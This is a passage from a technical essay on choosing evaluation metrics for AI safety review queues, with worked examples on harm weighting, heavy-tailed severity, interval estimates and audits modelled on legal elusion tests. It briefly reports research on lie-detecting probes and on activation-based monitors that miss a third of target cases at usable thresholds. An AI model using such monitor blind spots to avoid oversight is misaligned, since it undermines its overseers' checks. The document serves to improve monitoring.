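The strongest practical argument for AUROC is that it doesn't change just because failures become more common. *A mechanism-guided simulation framework for synthetic tax-risk data* tested one model on simulated firms while varying the share of positives. AUROC stayed near 0.971, while the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.670 when 1% were positive to 0.916 when 20% were. As with precision at k, a rise like this need not mean the scoring method has improved.

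AUROC can still change if the mix of harmless items changes. Abbasi and colleagues found that several detectors raised more false alarms on harmless sessions that resembled attacks than on ordinary ones. They also found that the choice of harmless sessions affected precision as much as prevalence did. A back-test should therefore include confusing cases in roughly the same proportion as the real queue.

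### Groups with few failures

Choosing a scoring method by its precision-recall area can also lead a team to neglect groups in which failures are rare. Suppose failures occur in 5% of a company's chats and 1% of its agent logs. Chats will probably fill most of the front of the queue, where corrections to the ranking raise the area most. The team might then keep improving its ranking of chats without moving agent failures, which could be much worse, closer to the front.

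McDermott and colleagues prove in their third theorem that the correction that most increases the area under the precision-recall curve will almost certainly be within the group where failures are more common. This holds if failures in the other group are rare enough by comparison and that group's scores are accurate probabilities.

They then tested the idea on simulated data with the same two rates, 5% and 1%. At each of 25 steps, a program made 15 small random changes to the ranking and kept whichever scored best. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups, while choosing by the precision-recall area improved it in the group with more positives and made it worse in the other.

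The results on real data were weaker. The researchers trained models on four public data sets and compared groups by sex and by race. The results were mixed where the groups had similar rates of positive cases, but the bias grew as the rates diverged, with a rank correlation of 0.905 across only eight comparisons. The proof also assumes accurate probabilities in the rarer group, which is a hard condition to meet.

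AUROC is only a partial remedy, because it doesn't account for an agent failure being worse than a bad chat. A safety team would do better to report recall at k separately for each product, language or type of failure, using positions in the shared queue. If overall recall rises while recall for agent failures falls, the team can decide whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

### Running a queue or comparing scoring methods

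Much of the dispute comes from people using metrics for different purposes. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses AUROC to study how well different internal representations in language models separate lies from honest answers. It leaves the choice of a threshold to later work and acknowledges that a deployed lie detector would need a strict limit on false alarms. That seems reasonable for a study of how models represent lies, but a team installing a monitor needs to know how much the monitor catches at the threshold they will use.

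A good AUROC may not be enough. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), monitors that combined an agent's internal activations with its observable behaviour had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 on two data sets. At thresholds chosen to keep the false-positive rate to 5%, they caught only 64% and 72% of the cases they were meant to detect, short of the study's 80% target. In the invented set, a 5% false-positive rate would mean about 50 wasted reads, the team's entire capacity.

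When failures are this rare, recall at a fixed false-positive rate is almost the same as recall at k, because nearly everything in the queue is a false alarm. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports recall at a 1% false-positive rate for this kind of costly monitoring. For 1,000 transcripts, that is the share of failures a team would catch if it stopped after reading about ten false alarms.

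Van Calster and colleagues object to a related measure, the partial AUROC, which covers only part of the range of false-positive rates. They say people choose the acceptable range without considering prevalence or costs. This objection is weaker for a review queue, where the number of reviewers sets the limit.

Someone comparing methods for many possible users needs an average over cutoffs, and the choice of what to average matters. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) studies models whose least confident predictions go to a person. The most common measure for such models averages the error rate among the predictions that nobody checks, but that rate can rise just because fewer unchecked predictions remain.

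Ranking D has the same problem. After 50 reviews, one of the 950 unread transcripts is severe, a rate of about 0.1%. After 899 reviews, the same transcript is one of 101 unread, so the rate rises to about 1% even though the team has missed no more failures. Traub and colleagues instead divide the number of missed failures by the total number of items, which gives 0.1% in both cases, and then average over every cutoff. Their measure changed the ranking of methods on five of six data sets. It also works with errors of different sizes, so a safety team could use its harm weights.

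### When no severe failure may be missed

Top-heavy measures are a poor choice if missing even one severe failure is unacceptable. Ranking D has an average precision of 0.75 because three of its four severe failures are in the top three positions. Moving the fourth from position 900 to position 100 would raise the score only to 0.76.

AUROC does better here, but it also lets severe failures ranked early make up for one ranked late. A ranking with severe failures at positions 1, 2, 3 and 400 has an AUROC of 0.90. A ranking with them at positions 120 to 123 has a lower AUROC, 0.88, even though a team using it could catch all four in 123 reviews instead of the 400 needed with the first ranking.

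The simplest alternative is to judge a ranking by the position of its last severe failure, which is also the number of reviews needed to catch them all. That number is 84 for ranking C and 900 for ranking D. A team that can do 50 reviews would learn that it needs 34 more to catch every severe failure with C, which it might be able to arrange, and that D needs a different scoring method.

Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra (2023) give this idea a formal basis in *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation*. They imagine every possible user who needs at least one of the relevant items in a search. Four relevant items give 15 such users, one for each combination of items a person might need. For a broad class of measures, they prove that the worst-off user is the one who needs only the lowest-ranked relevant item. That user could be a lawyer searching for the one document that decides a case, or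 a safety team whose lowest-ranked severe failure is the only one that reveals a new fault.

Common measures barely predict which ranking is better for the worst-off user. Diaz and colleagues generated 10,000 pairs of random rankings and checked which ranking in each pair scored higher on each measure. Average precision and nDCG gave the higher score to the ranking that was better for that user only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

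Rankings often tie on the position of the last relevant item, because many search systems return only the front of a list and researchers have to assume that everything missing is at the back. Diaz and colleagues break a tie by comparing the positions of the second-to-last relevant items, then the ones before those, until the rankings differ. Diaz's best-case rule for search engines works in the opposite direction, starting from the front.

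Comparing rankings from the last severe failure backward can also lead to a poor choice. If ranking D's last severe failure were at position 85, C would still rank higher because its last one is at 84. By choosing C, the team would read one fewer transcript to find every severe failure, but would catch three fewer of them right away. One wrong label can also decide the result, since a harmless transcript mislabeled "serious" might be at position 900. The measure works only on a test set in which somebody has found all the severe failures. It is best used with recall at k, and reviewers should recheck the label of whichever item comes last.

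### One family that includes both styles

Yadlowsky, Fleming and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, describe a family of measures that includes single cutoffs, top-heavy measures and measures of the whole queue. They designed it for deciding who should get a treatment first. In a review queue, the treatment is a review, and its effect is the harm the review prevents.

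We start with a curve that plots, for each share u, the average benefit of the items in the first u of the queue minus the average benefit of all items. In a queue of 1,000 transcripts, the height of the curve at u = 5% is how much more benefit per transcript the first 50 provide than a random selection would on average, so it ranks scoring methods in the same order as capture at 50. A team without a fixed cutoff can average the curve over all values of u.

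AUTOC is the plain area under this curve. Qini, which comes from marketing, multiplies the height at each point by u before adding, so it gives the front of the queue less influence. Each is equivalent to giving every item a weight that depends on its place:

AUTOC weight = −log(1 − F) − 1

Qini weight = F − 1/2

F is the item's score quantile, near 1 at the front of the queue and near 0 at the back, and the logarithm is natural. The Qini weight must be F − 1/2, because a random order scores zero only if the weights average zero. One equation in the first version of the preprint has F − 1 instead, but another equation in that version has F − 1/2, as does the revised version.

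AUTOC weights each item by its Savage score minus 1. In a queue of 1,000, that is about 6.5 for the first item, 2.0 for the fiftieth and −1 for the last. Qini's weights for the same items are about 0.50, 0.45 and −0.50, so they are symmetric between the front and back of the queue.

The table below gives the scores of rankings C and D as a share of a perfect order's score, first with all severe failures weighted equally and then with the harm weights. It assumes that D's extreme failure is the one at position 900.

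| | Ranking C | Ranking D |
|---|---:|---:|
| AUTOC, equal weights | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| Qini, equal weights | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| AUTOC, harm weights | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Qini, harm weights | 0.71 | −0.33 |

With equal weights, D scores higher on AUTOC and C scores higher on Qini, the same split as between average precision and AUROC. The Qini figures in the equal-weights row equal 2 × AUROC − 1. With harm weights, C scores higher on both. If the extreme failure were at position 1 instead, and a serious one at position 900, D would score higher on both, though only narrowly on Qini. For these two rankings, a team would gain more from including harm than from settling the argument about AUROC.

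Even with harm weights, these averages can't replace measuring the harm caught within a known cutoff. Both score C higher than D when D's extreme failure is at position 900, but a team with 50 reviews would catch about 20% of the harm with D and less than 1% with C.

Using a transcript's harm weight as its benefit also assumes that a review prevents all the harm. Yadlowsky and colleagues discuss a trial of aspirin in 19,435 stroke patients, in which those most likely to die seemed to benefit less from the drug, though the evidence was inconclusive. Reviewing the most severe failures may likewise help less. A review can't restore a file that an agent has permanently deleted, but a quick review might stop a milder fault from reaching thousands of other users.

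The choice of measure within this family can change the result of a real comparison. *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) used three such measures to compare methods for predicting who benefits from a treatment. On one standard test data set, a different method ranked first under each measure: the average effect in the top 20%, Qini and AUTOC. Across 111 data sets, the average Kendall's tau between the measures' rankings of the methods was only 0.355. Some of this disagreement may be noise among methods of similar quality, but it is large enough that a researcher could make a method look better by reporting only the most flattering measure.

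### Which measure for which purpose

The table below matches each purpose to a main measure and to a companion that covers part of its blind spot.

| Purpose | Primary measure | Companion measure | Known blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a queue with a fixed number of reviews | Harm-weighted capture at k | Number of severe failures in the first k | Anything just past k, and the order within the first k |
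| Send alerts when a score passes a threshold | Net benefit | Check that predicted probabilities match real rates | More alerts than people can read |
| Make sure that no severe failure is missed | Position of the last severe failure | Recall at k | One wrong label can set the score |
| Compare scoring methods when k is unknown but small | AUTOC with harm weights | Capture at several likely values of k | A severe failure far back may cost little |
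| Compare scoring methods for users with very different capacities | AUROC, with the severity cutoff stated | Harm capture curve | Counts parts of the queue that many users never read |
| Track a scoring method while prevalence changes | AUROC on a similar mix of harmless items | Recall at k | Says nothing about the number of false alarms |
| Check for neglected products, languages or types of failure | Recall at k within each group | Harm-weighted capture for the whole queue | Unstable in groups with very few failures |
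| Check whether two reviewers agree on severity | Kendall's tau-b | List of items that only one reviewer called severe | Many mild disagreements can outweigh one serious one |

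## How results change with skew and small numbers

Changing the harm weights, or having one more or one fewer severe failure in the test data, can change which of two rankings scores better in a back-test. A team should check how easily that could happen before it changes its queue.

### Changing the harm weights

Ranking A puts the severe failures last, and ranking B puts them first. With the tenfold weights, 50 reviews catch 13% of the harm under A and 85% under B. With the tier numbers 1 to 4 as weights, they would catch 53% under A and 15% under B.

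To find where the preference flips, suppose each tier counts m times as much as the one below it, so that the weights are 1, m, m² and m³. Since A's first 50 are 34 minor and 16 moderate failures, and B's are the four severe ones and 46 of the other 996 transcripts, the two catch the same amount of harm on average when

34 + 16m = m³ + 3m² + (46/996) × (80 + 16m)

which gives m ≈ 3.6.

| Each tier counts | Share of all harm in the four severe failures | Ranking A, capture at 50 | Ranking B, capture at 50 |
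|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 times the one below | 15% | 50% | 19% |
| 3 times | 30% | 45% | 33% |
| 3.6 times | 38% | 41% | 41% |
| 5 times | 56% | 32% | 58% |
| 10 times | 84% | 13% | 85% |

The multiplier m at which B overtakes A also depends on review capacity. It is 3.0 for 25 reviews and 4.3 for 100, because extra reviews let ranking A pick up more minor failures. The team doesn't need to agree on an exact multiplier if everyone thinks each tier is at least five times as bad as the one below, because B then wins at all three capacities.

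The same thing happens with the gains in nDCG. *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* (2015) gives the two usual choices in search research, the grade itself and 2^grade − 1. The table compares them with the harm weights.

| Gains, from minor to extreme | A, nDCG at 50 | B, nDCG at 50 | A, whole queue | B, whole queue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
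| 1, 3, 7, 15 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.98 |

A team that accepted the first set of gains as its software's default would choose the ranking that misses every severe failure. The second set counts an extreme failure as only 15 times as bad as a minor one, and the two rankings score nearly the same at 50.

The choice of gains can change which of two rankings scores higher only when there are at least three grades. In *Learning the Gain Values and Discount Factors of DCG*, Zhou, Zha and colleagues (2012) prove that if every item is either severe or not, all gains that favour the severe items lead to the same preference between any two rankings. They also give a three-item example where the preference changes, with gains of 3, 2 and 0.5 and discounts of 1.3 and 0.7 for the first two positions. Showing the middle item and then the least important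 one scores 2.95, while showing the least important one and then the most important scores 2.75. Squaring the gains keeps the items in the same order of importance but changes the scores to 5.4 and 6.6, so the second ranking wins.

Zhou and colleagues suggest learning the gains from people's choices between pairs of rankings. In their simulations, about 200 choices were enough to predict close to 95% of new ones. A safety team could try this by showing its reviewers two short queues and asking which they would rather have read. Neither queue should be perfect, because a perfect queue scores best under any sensible weights, so choosing it reveals nothing about them.

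### Heavier and lighter tails

Harm follows a Pareto distribution if the share of items with harm above x is proportional to x⁻ᵃ. The smaller the tail index a, the heavier the tail. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, derive how much of the total the worst items hold. If q is the share of items, then

share of harm in the worst q = q^(1 − 1/a)

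The last column of the next table applies this to a ranking that puts the worst 1% of items at the end and orders the rest perfectly.

| Tail index a | Harm in the worst 1% | Harm in the worst 5% | Caught by reading 5% when the worst 1% is at the back |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 4.6% | 14% | 11% |
| 2 | 10% | 22% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 37% | 18% |
| 1.1 | 66% | 76% | 12% |

That flawed ranking has a Kendall's tau of 0.96 in every row, because tau depends only on the order. But it catches about four fifths of what a perfect ranking would when a is 3, and less than a sixth when a is 1.1. Rank correlation and capture therefore tend to agree when the tail is light, and a team could use either. When the tail is heavy, a ranking with a good rank correlation can have almost any level of capture.

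The tail index, a, depends partly on the harm weights. In the invented set, a is about 0.67 with the tenfold weights, but about 2.2 if each tier is only twice as bad as the one below. Steeper weights therefore make a team's results noisier, because the results depend on fewer transcripts. Steeper weights may still be the right choice, and Wang found that severe errors thin out slowly in most language models, which gives some reason to expect heavy tails.

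A small sample usually makes harm look less concentrated than it is. Taleb and Douady simulated a Pareto distribution with a = 1.1, where the top 1% truly holds 66% of the total. In samples of 1,000, the top 1% held only 41% on average, and even in samples of 100 million it held 61%. A team whose monthly test set grew from 1,000 transcripts to 100,000 might think harm had become more concentrated when only the sample size had changed. Splitting the data makes the bias worse, so averaging the figures for separate products gives a lower estimate than pooling all the transcripts.

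### When counting errors stops working

Many evaluations estimate total cost by multiplying the number of errors by an average cost. Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, tested how much skew there can be before that method becomes unreliable. They studied weighted accuracy, which gives more credit for correct answers on the class that is more costly to get wrong. If all missed cases cost the same and all false alarms cost the same, the model with the highest weighted accuracy also has the lowest total cost.

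Lombardo and colleagues then let the costs vary. In one test, a company tries to predict which of 200 customers will leave, and a few large customers bring in much of the revenue. They generated many possible sets of predictions, ranked them by weighted accuracy and by true cost, and compared the two rankings. The rankings diverged noticeably when the large customers made up about 2% of customers or fewer and brought in about 60% of revenue or more. They stayed close when the large customers brought in 40% of revenue or less, or made up at least 5% of customers.

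The invented set is far too skewed for counting to work, since 0.4% of its transcripts account for 84% of the harm. If the weights only doubled at each tier, the same transcripts would account for 15%, and counting would probably work well enough. These limits come from one simulated business, so a safety team should treat them as rough. But the team can still use them for a quick check, by working out what share of the harm the worst 2% of its items account for before trusting any measure based on counts.

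Choosing the wrong measure can lead to a poor choice of model even without such extreme skew. Lombardo and colleagues used each of 24 measures to pick a model in four situations, then calculated how far the chosen model's total misclassification cost exceeded that of the best model available. Ordinary accuracy picked the best model in two situations, but its choice was 591 units above the lowest cost when positives were 20% of cases and a missed positive was weighted 99 times as heavily as a false alarm. Recall's choice was only 1 unit above the lowest cost in that situation, but 3,916 units above it when false alarms were weighted more heavily. Weighted accuracy's choices were never more than 7 units above the lowest cost.

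### When severe failures become more common

Prevalence affects the two families of measure differently. Suppose we replace harmless transcripts in the invented set with severe ones, while ranking A still puts all the severe failures last and ranking B still puts them first. B scores higher on recall at 50 as soon as there is one severe failure. A scores higher on Somers' D until there are about 44 severe failures in the 1,000 transcripts, 11 times as many as now. The two measures may therefore agree on test data with many severe failures but disagree on real traffic.

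Chance also affects how many severe failures a test set contains. If one transcript in 1,000 is an extreme failure on average, about 37% of samples of 1,000 will have none, 37% will have one and 26% will have two or more. Two teams sampling the same system in the same week could therefore report very different amounts of harm.

### Intervals for a handful of failures

Ranking B caught all four severe failures, but it may miss future ones. A 95% confidence interval is the usual way to express this uncertainty. It comes from a method whose intervals include the true rate in about 95% or more of repeated samples. The most familiar method assumes that errors follow a normal curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this method works badly on small tests of language models. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals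 included the true rate 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the interval shrinks to a single point.

The table gives the results of four methods for a test set with four severe failures. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) method guarantees at least 95% coverage. Wilson's method is an approximation that corrects the main faults of the normal approximation. The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that all recall rates are equally likely.

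| Severe failures caught | Normal | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 of 4 | 100–100% | 40–100% | 51–100% | 48–99% |
| 3 of 4 | 33–117% | 19–99% | 30–95% | 28–95% |
| 0 of 4 | 0–0% | 0–60% | 0–49% | 1–52% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because the exact interval is wider than necessary. For a safety team, the extra width is reasonable because the exact interval guarantees its coverage. Under all three intervals, a ranking that catches all four failures in a set could still miss about half of future ones. A ranking would have to catch 36 out of 36 failures to put the lower end of the exact interval above 90%. At the prevalence in the invented set, that would take about 9,000 transcripts.

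Even these intervals are too narrow if the failures are related. If the three serious transcripts all show the same fault, a detector for that fault catches all three or none, and the team has closer to two independent cases than four. Bowyer and colleagues describe the same problem in reading tests with several questions about one passage. The usual correction for grouped questions also gave poor coverage in their small simulated tests, so they favour a Bayesian model that includes the groups. A simpler precaution is to count distinct faults as well as transcripts.

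### Leaving out one transcript

Uncertainty intervals for recall weight every severe failure equally. A more direct check for harm-weighted capture is to take each transcript that accounts for much of the harm and recalculate the score without it.

| | Ranking A, capture at 50 | Ranking B, capture at 50 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All transcripts | 13% | 85% |
| Without one moderate failure | 12% | 86% |
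| Without one serious failure | 13% | 84% |
| Without the extreme failure | 36% | 58% |

Only the extreme failure makes much difference. Without it, B's lead falls from 72 percentage points to 22, but B still wins.

Other comparisons are less secure. If the failure that ranking D leaves at position 900 is the extreme one, 100 reviews catch 86% of the harm with ranking C and 21% with D. Without that failure, both catch 60%, so C's whole advantage comes from one transcript. The advantage is still real, since the purpose of the queue is to catch extreme failures. But before choosing C, the team should check that transcript's label and whether C placed it at position 81 for a reason that would apply to other extreme failures.

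Some teams might prefer to cap the largest weights. If the extreme failure counted 100 instead of 1,000, ranking A would catch 30% of the harm and ranking B 64%. Taddy, Lopes and Gardner (2016), in *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions*, warn that results from capped data are very sensitive to the cap. In a typical group in their eBay data, fewer than 0.05% of users spent more than $2,000, but those users accounted for 20% of all spending. A safety team can report a capped figure as one of several, but it shouldn't use the cap to reduce the influence of a transcript just because it is inconvenient.

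### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

The bootstrap is a popular way to get an interval for a measure that has no simple formula. Here, a program would draw 1,000 transcripts at random from the invented set, putting each one back before drawing the next, and calculate capture for the new set. It would do this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Some transcripts appear several times in a resample and others don't appear at all. The extreme transcript is missing from about 37% of resamples, appears once in another 37%, and appears at least twice in the rest. Ranking A's capture is around 36% when that transcript is missing, 13% when it appears once, and 8% or less when it appears more than once. The resulting range mostly reflects how many copies of that transcript the program drew.

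A worse problem is that the bootstrap can only draw on transcripts already in the sample. If the team's sample had contained no extreme failure, as would happen in more than a third of samples, every resample would lack one too. The bootstrap would then almost never estimate ranking A's capture to be as low as 13%. Recall has a similar problem when a ranking catches all four severe failures in the sample. The ranking then catches every severe failure in every resample that has any, so the interval again shrinks to 100%.

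More data usually fixes such problems, but not if the variance is infinite, as it is for a Pareto distribution with a tail index below 2. In *Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests*, Cavaliere, Fanelli and Georgiev (2025) explain that bootstrap results for an average settle into a normal curve as the sample grows if the variance is finite, but if it is infinite, they keep depending on which extreme values the original sample happened to contain, however large the sample. Taddy and colleagues estimated infinite variance in two thirds of their eBay groups, some of which had millions of users. A severity scale with a top tier limits how much any transcript can count, so its variance can't be infinite, but the bootstrap goes wrong in much the same way in a small sample with one dominant transcript.

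One standard remedy is to draw much smaller resamples. *Bootstrapping the Mean Vector for the Observations in the Domain of Attraction* (2015) recommends this for heavy-tailed data, but the guarantee applies only as samples become very large. Resamples of 100 transcripts from the invented set would leave out the extreme one 90% of the time.

Taddy and colleagues took a more promising approach. They resampled the ordinary values as usual but fitted a curve to those above a threshold, so their simulations could include values larger than any in the data. They also used larger sets of past data to estimate how heavy the tail was, which made their estimates more accurate. A safety team could similarly use several years of incidents to estimate how heavy its tail is, if it had used the same severity scale throughout.

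Cavaliere and colleagues test whether the bootstrap is safe to use by checking whether a small number of bootstrap results, 10 or 20 in their main example, could have come from a normal curve. For a review queue, a plot of the results will often be enough. If the results form separate clumps, then instead of an interval the team should report the metric with and without the transcript that causes the clumps.

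### Relevance against noise

Top-heavy measures cover the part of the queue that matters, but they depend on few cases. Measures of the whole queue use more of the data, so they tend to be steadier. Beam (2023), in *Resolving power*, proposes a way to weigh these qualities against each other. He gradually improves a simulated model and records how each measure responds. He then draws many random samples to see how much each measure varies by chance, and converts that variation into the amount of real improvement it could hide. A measure has greater resolving power when that amount is smaller.

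Beam compared AUROC with the area under the precision-recall curve. In samples of 10,000 with between 1% and 50% positives, AUROC could usually distinguish smaller improvements from chance variation. The smallest detectable improvement was typically about 10% larger with the precision-recall area, and about 30% larger when positives were rare and the model was poor. The precision-recall area did better only for excellent models, with an AUROC of 0.95, when no more than 20% of cases were positive. The pattern was the same in samples of 1,000, where the rarest setting had ten positives.

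Beam also compared AUROC with the precision-recall area on real hospital records from nearly 70,000 diabetes patients, about 9% of whom had returned within 30 days. AUROC's resolving power was 69.4, against 40.0 for the precision-recall area. In 499 trials, Beam used each measure to choose among six versions of a model, and the two measures led to different choices in 218. In those trials, the version chosen by AUROC did better on new data 67% of the time when judged by AUROC, and 61% of the time when judged by the precision-recall area. So a team that cares about the precision-recall area might still do better to choose its model by AUROC, though the average gains were small, at 0.0037 in AUROC and 0.0017 in the precision-recall area.

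The method assumes that a better model raises the scores of all positives in roughly the same way. Safety monitors often improve unevenly, because a new detector may catch one kind of failure and not help with the others. For example, counting moderate failures as positives gives a team 20 cases instead of four and a steadier AUROC, but that AUROC measures the wrong thing and is higher for ranking A than for ranking B.

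A reasonable compromise is to develop scoring methods using AUROC for severe failures alone, which takes account of every severe failure's position, and then judge the finished queue by capture. Even so, AUROC is imprecise when there are few severe failures. By the standard formula that Beam uses, an AUROC of 0.9 based on four severe failures in 1,000 transcripts has a standard error of about 0.10, which is too large to reliably distinguish that method from one with an AUROC of 0.8.

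### What to report

A useful report gives counts beside percentages, because "100% recall" sounds much stronger than "four out of four". It also shows results for several values of k and at least two sets of weights, and how they change when the most harmful transcript is removed. For rankings A and B, this all fits in one table.

| | A, k = 25 | A, k = 50 | A, k = 100 | B, k = 25 | B, k = 50 | B, k = 100 |
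|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Severe failures caught | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Exact 95% interval for recall | 0–60% | 0–60% | 0–60% | 40–100% | 40–100% | 40–100% |
| Harm caught, tenfold weights | 11% | 13% | 16% | 85% | 85% | 86% |
| Harm caught, threefold weights | 31% | 45% | 70% | 31% | 33% | 36% |
| Harm caught, tenfold weights, without the extreme failure | 31% | 36% | 44% | 57% | 58% | 60% |

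B is better unless the tiers are much closer together than the team believes. The intervals reflect only chance variation in which failures were in the test set. They are valid only if all the severe failures in the set have been found, which needs a separate check.

Since both rankings cover the same transcripts, the team should also compare them transcript by transcript, which shows where a lead comes from more clearly than two separate scores would. B's lead in harm caught at 50 is 72.5 percentage points. The extreme failure adds 64.9 points and the three serious ones add 19.5, while the minor and moderate failures that A catches subtract 11.9.

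Paired comparison still can't make up for having too few severe failures. B caught all four and A caught none, but if each failure were equally likely to favour either ranking, all four would favour the same one by chance one time in eight. Bringing that below one in 20 would take six failures, all favouring the same ranking. Bowyer and colleagues give the usual normal-curve formula for paired differences, but it fails here because four identical differences produce an interval with no width.

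The exact positions provide much stronger evidence than the counts. A ranking with no information about severity would almost never put all four severe failures in the last four places out of 1,000, so A must be scoring these failures lower than the others. The team should list the position of every severe failure, which takes four numbers per ranking and lets readers calculate recall for any k.

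## Estimating the severe failures nobody reviewed

A team that reads only the front of its queue can't calculate its recall, because it doesn't know how many severe failures exist. The back-tests of rankings A to D avoided this problem because every transcript in the invented set is labeled. A working team's labels mostly cover the transcripts its queue sent to reviewers.

### Why a queue looks perfect on its own findings

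Suppose a team uses ranking D, which has severe failures at positions 1, 2, 3 and 900, and reads the top 50 transcripts. It will find three severe failures and know of no others, so recall will appear to be 100% when it is really 75%. With ranking A, the team would find 16 moderate failures and no severe ones, and might conclude that its model never fails severely.

Missing labels can also make a better method look worse. Suppose a new ranking, E, puts the four severe failures in the first four places, starting with the one that D ranked 900th. Nobody has read that transcript, so the team's software counts it as harmless. E's first result is therefore treated as a false alarm, and its average precision is calculated as 0.64, compared with 1 for D. The true figures are 1 for E and 0.75 for D. If the team instead leaves unlabelled transcripts out of the calculation, both rankings score 1, and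 E still gets no credit for the failure that only it would have caught.

The team can fix this by reading every transcript in the new method's top 50 that nobody has read before. This adds at most 47 reviews here, since the two rankings share at least three transcripts. The team can then compare the rankings without knowing how many severe failures exist. E catches four and D catches three, so D's recall is three quarters of E's, whatever the total. To find the actual recall of either ranking, the team has to look at transcripts that neither ranking put near the top.

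### The random audit

If a share p of the unread items are severe failures, a random audit of n of them has a chance of about (1 − p)ⁿ of finding none. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a team that finds no severe failures can take 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the rate, which is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering et al., 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report no deaths or complications in a series of more than 30 operations.

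| Items read, none severe | 95% upper bound on the rate | Severe failures that could remain among 10 million unread items |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

A team that spends five of its 50 weekly reviews on an audit would need 60 weeks to read 300 items, and the model might have changed by then. Even a bound of 1% is well above the 0.4% prevalence in the invented set. If the team read 300 of that set's 950 unread transcripts and found no severe failures, the other 650 could still contain up to seven. An audit of this size can reveal a common kind of failure that the queue misses but can't rule out a rare one.

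### From one find to an estimate

If an audit does find a severe failure, the team can estimate how many the queue missed. Each sampled item stands for 1 divided by its chance of selection, so we add up those numbers for the severe failures found:

estimated missed failures = Σ 1 / πᵢ

Here πᵢ is the chance that the audit would select item i. Suppose reviewers at a busier service find four severe failures in their queue and leave 100,000 transcripts unread. The team audits 1,000 of these (1%) and finds one severe failure. That failure represents 100 among the unread transcripts, so the team estimates that it missed about 100 and that its recall is 4/104, or about 4%.

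Finding only one severe failure leaves the estimate very uncertain. The exact 95% interval for a count of 1 runs from 0.025 to 5.57. Multiplying by 100 gives 2.5 to 557 missed failures, so recall could be anywhere from about 1% to 61%. If 100 severe failures had been missed, reviewers auditing 10,000 transcripts would find about ten. Finding ten would narrow the range to between 48 and 184 missed failures, and recall to between 2% and 8%, but few teams can read ten times as many transcripts.

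The recall estimate is also biased. If the queue has missed 100 failures, the team will find none of them in about 37% of 1,000-transcript audits, and will then estimate recall at 100%. Over many such audits, the estimated number of missed failures is right on average, but the recall estimates average 39%, about ten times the true figure. Oard and Webber (2013), in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, a survey of how lawyers search for evidence, warn that recall estimates of this kind can be substantially biased. Reporting the number of missed failures, with its interval, is safer than reporting recall alone.

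Labelling mistakes also matter more in an audit than elsewhere. If reviewers wrongly label one in 1,000 harmless transcripts as severe, an audit of 1,000 transcripts will contain one such mistake on average. If the audit sampled 1% of the unreviewed transcripts, that mistake adds 100 to the estimated number of missed failures. A second person should check every transcript labelled severe in an audit, which takes little time because there are so few.

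### The elusion test in legal discovery

Lawyers in the United States already run audits like this. Each side in a civil case must hand over documents that are relevant to the other side's requests, and a company with many emails relies on software to find them. An elusion test estimates elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant. The law firm Sidley describes the test as a review of a random sample from the "null set" of discarded documents, which contains those that matched no search term and those that reviewers judged irrelevant.

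Courts sometimes require an elusion test. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* describes *City of Rockford*, a case in which the two sides had agreed on a simple keyword search. The court still required a random sample of the discarded documents and found the extra work proportionate.

In a patent dispute over a fan worn around the neck, one company sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in its null set (those its search had not returned) and found two relevant ones, according to the decision on FindLaw, a legal website. Each sampled document stands for about 246, so the search had missed an estimated 493 relevant documents, with a 95% interval from about 60 to 1,780.

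Nobody can work out recall from an elusion rate alone, even one as low as two in 2,397, or 0.08%. In this case, recall would be about 91% if the search had found 5,000 relevant documents, but only 17% if it had found 100. A low elusion rate is even more misleading for severe failures, because they are rare even in a pile that contains all of them. Ranking A leaves every severe failure unread, and its elusion rate is only 0.4%.

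Samples of about 2,400 documents are common in these cases. Oard and Webber trace the number to a target of plus or minus two percentage points at 95% confidence, which a sample of 2,399 documents is always enough to meet. Two percentage points of 590,706 documents is nearly 12,000, so the target is far too loose for rare documents, although the actual interval is much narrower when the rate is close to zero. A safety team would do better to base its sample size on how many missed failures it could tolerate.

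Some lawyers estimate the total number of relevant documents from a random sample of the whole collection. e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012) describes a search where this method put the share of relevant documents at about 0.13%, and cautions that the estimate was very uncertain. At that rate, a sample of 2,399 documents would contain about three relevant ones, and the top of the 95% interval for the total would be 14 times the bottom.

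Still, a rough estimate is better than the searchers' own impression. Oard and Webber describe an experiment by Blair and Maron, in which lawyers in a real case were to stop only once they felt sure that their searches had turned up three quarters of what was relevant. The same lawyers then judged a sample of the remaining documents, which indicated that they had found only about 20% of the relevant ones.

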